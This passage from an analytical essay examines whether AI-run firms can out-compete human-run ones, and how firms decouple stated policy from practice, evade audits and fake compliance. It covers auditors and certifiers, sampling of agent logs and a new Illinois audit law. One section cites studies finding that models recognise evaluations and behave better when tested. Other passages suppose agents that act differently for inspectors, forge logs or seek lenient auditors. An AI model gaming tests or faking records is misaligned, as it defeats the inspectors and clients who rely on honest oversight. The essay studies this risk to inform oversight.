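The left side is the share of sales the AI-run firm keeps, multiplied by its profit per sale. The right side is just the human-run firm's profit per sale, since that firm keeps all its sales.

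In an invented example, a human-run firm and an AI-run firm both charge 110 per sale, but each sale costs the human-run firm 100 and the AI-run firm 70. On 100 sales, the human-run firm earns 10 each, or 1,000. The AI-run firm earns 40 each, so it needs only 25 sales to match that. Starting from the same 100 sales, it earns more as long as it loses less than 75% of them.

Solving for d gives the break-even loss, (cH − cA) / (p − cA), which is the AI-run firm's cost advantage divided by its profit per sale. If the price and the human-run firm's cost stay the same, the break-even loss varies with the AI-run firm's cost as follows.

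| AI-run firm's cost per sale | Its profit per sale | Share of sales it can lose and still match its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 33% |
| 90 | 20 | 50% |
| 70 | 40 | 75% |
| 50 | 60 | 83% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% |

Even if its sales fell by about 80%, the drop Luo and colleagues measured among loan customers in 2019, an AI-run firm with costs of 50 would still make more profit than its human-run rival. Stronger competition among human-run firms makes an unaccepted form even more viable. If competition pushes the price down to 102, the human-run firm earns only 2 per sale, and an AI-run firm with costs of 70 can lose almost 94% of its sales before its profit falls below the human-run firm's.

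The cheaper firm can also cut its price to win customers back. At a price of 95, it would still earn 25 per sale, while its rival would lose 5. But it can't cut too far, because people suspect hidden drawbacks when an autonomous seller's offer is too generous.

These calculations assume that cost per sale stays the same as sales fall, which is more realistic for software than for a shop that pays rent. They also assume that AI-run firms are cheaper to run. Andon Market's revenue was far below the cost of running its AI, so a firm like that would lose even if nobody objected to the AI.

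### Why a refusal works differently

A large enough cost advantage can offset a penalty that reduces sales, but not a refusal that stops them. If a pharmacy cannot get a licence, or a trader cannot get any bank account, d is 1 and the left side of the condition is zero, so cutting costs from 70 to 7 makes no difference.

The banks and licensing offices that can refuse an AI-run firm matter more than the much larger number of people who would prefer not to deal with it. If two-thirds of café owners dislike AI-run bookkeepers, a cheap one can still serve the remaining third. But if the law requires a licensed bookkeeper and the licensing office won't license an AI-run firm, that firm can't lawfully serve any of them.

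Scott makes a related distinction between bodies that can impose a structure on organizations and bodies that can only pay for it. He expected changes based on recognized authority to meet little resistance and go fairly deep. He thought payments were unlikely to have strong or lasting effects on the work itself, and that the funder's aims would show up more in the reports it received. When the National Endowment for the Arts gave American states conditional grants, it mainly reshaped the state arts councils that handled the money and had less effect on the arts organizations. An insurer that offers AI-run firms a discount for human supervision might similarly improve the firms' reports about supervision more than the supervision itself.

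A refusal has this force only if the firm can't get accepted elsewhere. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 90% chance of refusing an AI-run firm, and each decides independently. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%, so the firm has about an 88% chance of finding an account. Banks that follow the same rules and buy the same checking software don't decide independently, which would make the firm's chances worse. But an AI agent can fill in 20 applications in an afternoon, and researchers have had to test how reliably real banks refuse.

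### Between compliance and defiance

In *To be different, or to be the same?*, Deephouse (1999) reasoned that a company faces less competition if it differs from its rivals but looks more legitimate if it resembles them. Both advantages help performance, so he expected moderately different companies to do best. His data on commercial banks over several years supported this, and he concluded that firms should be "as different as legitimately possible".

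For an AI-run bookkeeper, that would mean using an ordinary company registration and contracts while differing from its rivals in price and speed. But Deephouse studied how similar banks' strategies were, and a bank can change its strategy gradually, for example by moving a little more money into property loans. Human control is harder to adjust by degrees. A firm that looks ordinary otherwise may still lose its account when its bank learns that no human is in charge.

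In 1991 Christine Oliver set out a wider range of responses, which the textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?* summarizes. An organization can acquiesce, compromise, avoid the pressure, defy it or try to manipulate those who exert it. If a bank asked an AI-run firm for a human director, the firm could acquiesce by appointing one with real power over the agents. It could compromise by offering a person who approves only large payments. It could avoid the demand by selling through a human-run partner, or defy it by trading in a currency that needs no bank. Manipulation would mean trying to change the rule itself. The chapter describes this happening on a large scale in the 1980s, when corporate interests persuaded most American states to pass laws against takeovers.

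Oliver expected organizations to comply more readily when they stood to gain from it, and to resist more when they faced conflicting demands from outsiders or depended little on them. An AI-run design studio paid by customers in ten countries could resist more easily than an AI-run care home with one licensing office and one public funder.

However, the chapter adds that some rules are so familiar that managers never think of disobeying them. An AI agent that has absorbed the same habits from human writing may not think of it either. But an agent whose owner has told it to find the cheapest lawful structure could well list options that a human manager would be embarrassed to raise.

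### Whether governments can still shape such firms

Much of an AI-run firm's financial advantage could come from paying workers less and charging customers more. In his 2026 article on the "algorithmic corporation", Davis describes the American app ShiftKey, on which nurses compete for a shift by naming the lowest hourly rate they will take. When 40 volunteers for the Groundwork Collective ordered the same items from the same stores through Instacart at the same time, they got different prices. Davis expects AI agents to automate such practices, pushing each worker's pay down to the least they will accept and each customer's price up to the most they will pay. In the condition above, lower pay reduces cA, and charging customers individually raises the price the AI-run firm can get.

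The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki doubts that governments could do much about this, because an algorithm that controls a company can easily move it to a more lenient state. Davis accepts the danger but thinks governments still have the tools to deal with it. He names three, which would affect the firm in different ways.

Labour law could treat anyone who meets certain minimum standards as an employee, with the rights that follow. That would raise the AI-run firm's costs. If they rose from 70 to 90, the share of sales it could afford to lose would fall from 75% to 50%. Antitrust and consumer law could limit charging people different prices for the same thing, which would lower the firm's average price. Neither change would affect the part of the firm's advantage that comes from doing work faster, such as having an agent reconcile a month's receipts in a minute.

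His third proposal is that company law should require transparency about owners and directors, so that only humans can own a business. This rule excludes non-human owners outright, so no cost advantage can overcome it if states enforce it. It is also the proposal most vulnerable to LoPucki's objection, because a firm can register in another state or name an owner who does nothing. Labour and consumer law are harder to escape because they apply where people work and shop. A government could likewise apply the ownership rule to every firm that hires or sells within its borders, wherever the firm is registered.

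The takeover laws of the 1980s suggest that American states will act against a competitive threat when established companies ask them to. But governments may not want to restrict AI-run companies. Delaware, by Davis's account, gets about a quarter of its budget from fees connected with company registration, and its draft bill would allow AI managers.

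## Conforming on paper without changing practice

A law that requires a human director affects how a firm operates only if the director does something. A director who does nothing meets the company registry's requirement just as well and leaves an AI-run firm's cost advantage almost intact. Sociologists have studied this kind of compliance in human organizations since the 1970s and have found a good deal of it, much of it in organizations nobody would call fraudulent.

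### Structures adopted for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure from its members' day-to-day work. The formal structure consists of the organization chart, the departments, and the written goals and policies. Earlier theories assumed that this structure coordinated the work, although researchers kept finding organizations whose members broke the rules and ignored decisions. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organizations have these structures because society expects them. A company puts up a No Smoking sign, whether or not anyone enforces it, because without one it could face a charge of negligence. It may also commission economic forecasts that nobody reads, which managers can use to show that they decided prudently if its plans fail.

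The structures outsiders expect often get in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organization that refused to conform would lose support. If it admitted that its structure had little to do with its work, or promised to reform, it would be conceding that the structure was wrong. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations usually separate the structure from the work instead, which they called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't watch them closely. Goals become vague, and figures on results become hard to find. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but try to ignore how many they cure.

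This arrangement is safe only while nobody looks closely, so Meyer and Rowan expected such organizations to minimize inspection. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) adds that an organization that cannot avoid scrutiny will try to control it. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this gives them a more stable relationship with the organization than inspection would. Inspection also damages morale by implying that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest.

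Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought that people who publicly commit themselves to an organization also try to make things work behind the scenes, often by breaking its formal rules. A school with a useless curriculum policy can still have teachers who teach well. It is less clear what would make up for a useless policy in an AI-run firm. Its agents might improvise as the teachers do, but they would not be under social pressure from colleagues to do so.

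### Carrying out a policy that does not work

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) use the term "policy-practice decoupling" for the gap Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organization formally adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Bromley and Powell also describe "means-ends decoupling", in which the organization carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose. They argue that this second gap has become more common and matters more.

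Suppose an AI-run bookkeeping firm tells its licensing office that a qualified person reviews every payroll. If nobody does, that is policy-practice decoupling. If somebody spends a minute on each of the day's 400 payrolls before approving it, the firm has followed its policy. But a minute is too short to notice that a café has recorded its waiters as self-employed, so the review protects nobody, which is means-ends decoupling.

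Better monitoring narrows the gap between policy and practice but can widen the gap between practice and results. An inspector can easily check whether a review took place, because the reviewer leaves a signature and a time. To check whether reviews prevent mistakes, the inspector would need to know how many mistakes would have happened without them. A firm under pressure to prove that it follows its policies will therefore produce more of what inspectors can count. Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to become more complex internally, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their main goals.

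Both gaps have already appeared in shops run by AI agents. At Andon Market, Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. Claudius's overseer, Seymour Cash, reviewed requests for lenient treatment but approved most of them. Means-ends decoupling will probably be more common in AI-run firms, because software reliably performs prescribed steps. An agent that checks every invoice against a list of 50 questions will have a perfect compliance record even if the list omits the most important question.

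### Promises compared with conduct

Decoupling is hard to measure because organizations rarely publish what they failed to do. Share buybacks are an exception. In a buyback, a company returns cash to its shareholders by purchasing its own shares, and the number it buys is on record. In the late 1980s, American investors wanted proof that managers were not wasting spare cash, and companies often announced buybacks to reassure them. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized companies. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

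A plan sets the number of shares the company may buy but doesn't oblige it to buy any. On average, the companies had left unbought about 57% of the shares authorized under their earlier plans. Westphal and Zajac also report that companies never granted any shares under 54% of the long-term incentive plans they adopted for their chief executives, supposedly to tie pay to performance.

Westphal and Zajac found that companies carried out less of their plans to buy shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, or when they shared directors with companies that had not followed through on their own plans. Both findings held after allowing for cash flow, debt and share performance, which matters because some companies may have meant to buy and then run short of cash. The effect of the chief executive's power is small. Companies bought about 9% of the available shares in an average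 year, and a chief executive with one standard deviation more power reduced that by about 0.4 percentage points. The effect of shared directors is larger. Companies tied to ones that had bought nothing bought about 2 percentage points less than companies tied to ones that had bought everything they announced. This effect of shared directors resembles the copying that Vaid found among AI agents.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 companies over ten years and found that share prices rose after companies adopted incentive plans, even plans they did not use. Adopting a plan without using it also made a company less likely to introduce reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control. In a later article, Westphal and Zajac suggest that even investors who doubt a plan may buy the shares if other investors seem to believe in it.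 A bank could likewise accept a certificate it doubts if it expects the regulator to accept it.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to use their incentive plans, while later adopters were more likely to have them for show. If the same pattern holds for AI-run organizations, a licensing office could be misled by its first few applicants. They might appoint directors who do real work, which might lead the office to accept a named director as a sign of human control just as newer firms began to appoint directors who do nothing.

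Broad promises about workers and the environment seem no more reliable. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve workers, communities and customers as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) compares the companies whose chief executives signed with similar companies, and finds that the signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often and paid more in penalties. The comparison covers only violations that regulators found, and regulators may watch famous companies more closely. Even so, signing did not indicate better conduct.

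The gap between policy and practice is not always deliberate. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies, and found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. An inspector who looks only for lies would miss unintended gaps, such as Luna's forgotten attendance policy.

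### How an empty policy can become real

A policy adopted for show can still change an organization later. *From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting policy to satisfy outsiders, while its managers went on distributing money as before. But to keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who understood the new methods. These recruits believed in the policy, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to follow it.

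Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a similar finding by Lauren Edelman. Organizations responded to employment equity laws by changing their structures and later their practices, although they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. A gatekeeper that accepts compliance on paper might therefore see some change in practice within a few years.

In Tilcsik's case, this happened because of people the agency hired for appearance's sake. An AI-run firm that needs someone to talk about compliance can use another copy of the same model, which brings no convictions from a previous job. A human director hired only for a signature might start to ask questions, but an owner who doesn't want questions can choose someone who already directs 300 other companies.

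AI agents could also close the gap between policy and practice in a way that human staff would not. People usually know which policies their employer takes seriously without being told in writing. An agent that finds a review policy among the firm's documents may simply follow it. To prevent this, the owner would have to tell the agent to ignore the policy, and that instruction would be evidence that the firm didn't intend to follow it, if anyone kept and read the instruction.

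### How much fraud anyone catches

Whether an organization benefits from faking conformity depends partly on its chance of getting caught, which is hard to estimate because undetected fraud leaves no record. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American listed companies until the scandal at its client Enron brought it down. Andersen's other clients then had new auditors, and journalists and investors were checking them for similar fraud. Frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were therefore more likely to be discovered at these companies than elsewhere.

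Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They then divided the rate of discovered fraud among other companies, which faced ordinary scrutiny, by the rate among former Andersen clients:

share of fraud normally caught = rate found under ordinary scrutiny / rate found under intense scrutiny

The published estimates imply that auditors helped expose 7 frauds among 353 former Andersen clients, or about 2.0%, and 14 among 2,404 other companies, or about 0.6%. The rate for other companies was therefore 0.29 times the rate for former Andersen clients. For serious accounting restatements, which are far more numerous, the ratio was 0.34. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate fraud is caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They also estimate that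 about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since the companies settled these cases before any court ruled on intent.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies before the collapse. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in 2004 to 2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded. The second is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. That is almost certainly too strong, and if some frauds stayed hidden, the true share caught is below a third.

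Small firms may be even less likely to be caught. For securities fraud that leads to a shareholder lawsuit, the estimated share caught was 47% among companies with more than $750 million in assets and 29% among smaller ones. Dyck and colleagues think this is because lawyers have less to gain from suing a company without much money. An AI-run bookkeeping firm would be far smaller than any company in these data and would have no public shareholders to sue it.

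### When faking is cheaper than complying

Let C be the yearly cost of really complying with a requirement and a the yearly cost of only appearing to. Let q be the chance of detection in a year and F the penalty. An honest firm pays C. A faking firm pays a and can expect to lose qF on average, so faking is cheaper when

C − a > qF

Suppose a qualified supervisor would cost an AI-run firm $100,000 a year, while a supervisor in name only, with the right paperwork, would cost $10,000. Faking supervision would save the firm $90,000 a year. If the chance of detection is 5% a year, the firm would take 20 years on average to be caught and would save $1.8 million in that time. The penalty would have to exceed $1.8 million to make real supervision cheaper.

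| Yearly chance of detection | Average wait for detection | Penalty needed to make honesty cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | $9 million |
| 5% | 20 years | $1.8 million |
| 10% | 10 years | $900,000 |
| 30% | About 3 years | $300,000 |

Dyck and colleagues estimate the share of frauds that are ever caught, so their figure can't replace q without conversion. If a fraud lasts five years and the chance of detection is the same each year, catching a third of such frauds implies a yearly chance of about 8%. If it lasts eight years, the yearly chance is about 5%.

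A small firm may not have $1.8 million. If it has $50,000 in the bank and the owner is not personally liable, the most it can lose is $50,000 plus the value of staying in business. Leaving that value aside, even certain detection would not deter the firm, because a year of faking saves $90,000. If it had $200,000 to lose, the yearly chance of detection would have to exceed 45% to deter it. An owner who can restart the same software under a new name loses little from closure, although the threat of personal punishment could still be a deterrent.

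This calculation leaves out honesty, which keeps many people from cheating even when cheating would be profitable. It also treats the owner as indifferent to risk. Most owners of human-run firms probably fear exposure more than its average cost would justify, because it could end their careers. An owner of 50 small AI-run firms can spread the risk across them and may come close to treating penalties as an ordinary expense.

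### Cheap documents and missing witnesses

AI agents make it much cheaper to fake compliance. In the example, faking already cost only $10,000, so reducing that to almost nothing raises the penalty needed to deter it only from $1.8 million to $2 million. The penalty has to rise more where faking used to be expensive. If inventing convincing minutes, training records and incident reports once cost $60,000 a year, a penalty of $800,000 was enough. If an agent can write them all for $1,000, the penalty has to be almost $2 million.

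AI agents can also make real compliance cheaper. Suppose an agent can check every invoice for $20,000 a year, faking the checks would cost $1,000, and a firm that fakes them has a 5% chance of being caught each year. Any penalty above $380,000 then makes faking more expensive on average than doing the checks. AI may therefore reduce faking wherever software can do the required work. It does much less where the rules require a capable person to understand and control the firm, because the firm must still pay that person a salary.

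AI-run firms may also have nobody inside who could expose them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger role in detecting fraud than investors, auditors and the market regulator. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward. A firm without staff has no employees with that access who could report fraud or talk to journalists.

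Some agents might report their own firms. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments, but it told the people who had set the task, and its instructions included an invitation to do so. Telling a tax office about an owner's fraud would be a much larger step, and an owner who worried about it could choose a different model or give each agent too small a part of the work to recognize the fraud. Clients, former contractors and the bank would still see some of what the firm does, but mostly its results, which reveal little about whether a supervisor is actually supervising.

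### Inspecting agents that recognize a test

Since a copy of an agent costs little to run, an inspector could test it directly, for example by giving it an invented payroll with an illegal deduction. However, the agent may behave better in the test than in its ordinary work. Human firms also behave better during an inspection, but they can't easily change the habits of their whole staff for a day, while AI agents may be able to change their behaviour from one task to the next.

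In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test material and records of real use. The best models told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being tested. Models have become considerably more capable since, so newer ones may recognize tests that 2025 models did not.

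An agent that passes a test on an inspector's invented payroll may therefore treat a real one differently. Nobody at the firm would have to plan this, and the owner might not know about it. This would be policy-practice decoupling inside the agent itself, which would behave well for inspectors but differently for clients.

Records of ordinary work avoid part of this problem because the agent did not know which jobs an inspector would later choose. They are also more detailed than the records a human firm keeps. An AI agent's log can include every document it opened and every message it sent, so an inspector could see that it skipped a check, which a human bookkeeper's records would not show. An inspector would learn much more from such a log than from a policy manual.

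A firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would produce more than three million log entries a year, too many for anyone to read, but an inspector can check a random sample. If 1% of payrolls contain a violation, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling works much less well for rare misconduct. If one payroll in 10,000 contains a violation, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including one.

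Sampling also works only if the inspector chooses the sample, recognizes a violation in it and has the real log. An agent that can invent minutes can also invent log entries, and the reasons it records for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. An inspector could compare the entries with records the firm does not control, such as bank statements and the emails its clients received. This would expose an invented payment, but it could not show whether the supervisor who approved a real one had read anything first.

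## Why auditors, rating agencies and certifiers fail

Comparing a firm's records with its bank statements takes time, and few governments employ enough inspectors to do it for every firm. Private gatekeepers do much of the checking instead. Auditors examine accounts, rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower won't repay, and certifiers check products or factories against a standard. The firm being examined usually chooses and pays them.

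### Why anyone believes a paid checker

An investor who can't count a company's inventory herself has little reason to trust the company's own figure. An auditor's signature gives her more reason, because the auditor might damage its reputation and lose other clients if it signed false accounts.

Suppose an auditor has 100 clients that each pay $50,000 a year, and it would lose half of them if it were caught signing one false report. Refusing to sign a client's false accounts costs the auditor $50,000 a year, while signing puts $2.5 million a year at risk. An auditor that cared only about money would sign only if the chance of exposure was below 2%.

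The incentive to protect a firm's reputation weakens when the staff who judge a client depend on that client more than the firm as a whole does. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. This was a small share of Andersen's revenue but a large share of its Houston office's. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997, in accounts that Andersen had approved. The loss of its reputation destroyed Andersen, but only after years of false accounts.

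A client that can choose its checker can look for a lenient one, and this can work even if every checker is honest. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing a fault, a company that quietly tries five has a 67% chance that at least one will miss it.

An honest auditor or certifier can also fail because the client controls the evidence. A factory owner, for example, can pass an inspection without bribing the certifier by showing them only the clean part of the factory.

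### Mortgage securities, Wirecard and breast implants

A mortgage security pays investors out of the repayments on thousands of home loans. Before 2008, the banks that assembled these securities chose the rating agencies and paid them, often only if they used the rating. One of them, Moody's, gave its top grade, which indicates almost no risk, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated securities. The mistake came to light when house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying. Moody's began downgrading in large numbers in July 2007, when many of the securities were about a year old.

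The agencies could have made an honest mistake, since many people who earned nothing from ratings also misjudged house prices. But two studies cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that payment also mattered. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that assessed pooled debts at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

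The auditor EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before the company admitted that much of its reported cash probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* first raised doubts about Wirecard's accounting in 2015, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Reporters later tried to visit the offices of business partners that supposedly produced most of Wirecard's profit, and found tiny offices or none at all. On April 24, 2019, the newspaper described internal documents in which three such partners accounted for over half of the company's 2016 revenue. The next day, Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with EY's approval.

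The fraud came out in June 2020, five years after the first articles, while EY was auditing the 2019 accounts. EY told Wirecard that the banks supposedly holding €1.9 billion for it had said the confirmations Wirecard submitted were forged. The company filed for insolvency nine days later.

EY does not seem to have been careful enough in auditing Wirecard, though forged papers can deceive even a careful auditor. Germany's audit watchdog found that EY had breached its professional duty in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. The watchdog fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients for two years, although EY could renew existing contracts. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that the watchdog did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally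 or negligently. A court text published by WPK (2026), the German auditors' chamber, cites an accountant appointed to investigate, who could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts on the documents he examined.

EY's liability is still undecided. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled that investors could not use a joint test case against EY, and the investors' lawyers plan to resume individual suits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

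TÜV Rheinland, a German safety body, certified that breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) met safety rules. PIP had filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received PIP implants made between 2001 and 2010, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. French health inspectors found the silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits, which TÜV announced in advance.

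TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The EU's highest court largely accepted this view in 2017. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) explains that certifiers did not generally have to inspect the products and could rely on the manufacturer's data.

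French appeal courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have noticed. In 2021, one found that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorized supplier to fill the implants it made, a discrepancy the court called "obvious", according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). German courts dismissed claims against TÜV in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The EU later changed its medical device rules, and certifiers must now also make unannounced visits.

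### Honest audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much of the trouble comes from the way clients hire their checkers, which scandals can't show. The most polluting factories in Gujarat must submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator.

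The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

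Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

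The colleges also checked some plants that had stayed under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as below the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Auditors had also reported readings just below the limit for some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

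The published estimates for all pollutants together imply the following figures.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings below the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings below the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Largest possible share of the auditors' "below the limit" reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. It assumes that auditors never reported a violation at a plant that complied, so the true shares may be lower. Under the old rules, an auditor's approval gave the regulator very little information. Without reading any report, an official could have guessed that 56% of readings were below the limit, and an approval raised that share to 66% at best.

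The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Duflo and colleagues can't determine how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, auditors would still win clients by being known as lenient.

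Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

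The share of readings below the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant's readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were above the limit by a factor of less than one and a half. Honest audits therefore changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

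Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. They also knew of no other market in which someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor.

### Audits that never become scandals

Enron and Wirecard are famous because their auditors failed so badly, which makes them a poor guide to the average audit. The Gujarat study is better evidence because the researchers chose the plants without regard to any scandal. But its findings may not apply to large accounting firms, which have more to lose from a bad audit than Gujarat's environmental auditors, who worked for very low fees with hardly any supervision.

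Ordinary inspections can work well. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection with similar ones that it had not. Injuries fell by about 9% more at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. But the inspectors worked for the government, and employers neither chose nor paid them.

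Michael Minnis found in 2011 that privately held American companies that paid for an audit were charged about 0.69 percentage points less interest on their debt, and that lenders relied more on their figures when setting the rate. Safer companies may be more willing to pay for an audit, so the audit may not explain the whole difference. Still, lenders risk their own money and would have little reason to use audited figures if they were usually worthless.

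The sample of known failures is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out false reports that nobody has discovered. If only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, auditors have probably approved false accounts in many audits that still look successful. Client-paid audits probably catch honest mistakes and discourage careless fraud, but they seem much weaker against a client that prepares false evidence or can easily replace its auditor.

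### When AI agents hire the auditor

An AI-run firm could easily be this kind of client. Its agents could read all of each auditor's published reports, estimate how often each one objects, and approach the most lenient auditor first. If one owner runs many firms on the same software, they could all use what any one of them learns about an auditor.

Such an owner could also become too valuable for the auditor to lose. Suppose one person owns 40 of the 100 firms in the earlier example. Refusing to sign false accounts for that owner would cost the auditor $2 million a year, while exposure would still cost $2.5 million. Signing would then be profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 80%, compared with a threshold of 2% when each client had a different owner. The auditor might not realize how much it depended on one person if the firms were registered under different names.

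The Wirecard and PIP cases suggest that auditors of AI-run firms should check the firms' dealings with banks and suppliers. EY's last audit exposed the forgeries because the banks reported on the money themselves, and PIP's gel purchases could have revealed its fraud without anybody cutting open an implant. An AI-run bookkeeping firm buys the use of an AI model from a developer. If the firm claims that a second agent rechecks every payroll, the developer's bill should show enough use for the extra work. A bill that is far too low would be as suspicious as PIP's missing gel purchases. The auditor would have to get the bill directly from the developer, since an agent could forge a copy. Even a large enough bill would not show that the second agent checked anything useful.

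Repeating part of an auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, might be cheaper for AI-run firms than for factories, because a second auditor could examine the same logs without travelling. But the agents may have changed since the first audit. A factory will usually have the same boiler two weeks later, whereas a firm can replace its AI model in a minute. The second auditor would need access to the model version that did the audited work, and to the instructions it had at the time.

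None of this would help much if the client still picked and paid the auditor. Random assignment from a central pool should suit small AI-run firms fairly well, because their records are already digital and a new auditor would have less to learn than at a large company. But someone would have to set up the pool, and every firm in it would have to contribute.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

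The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only American AI law that requires independent audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). It covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it requires audits only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but do not require an audit.

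From January 1, 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

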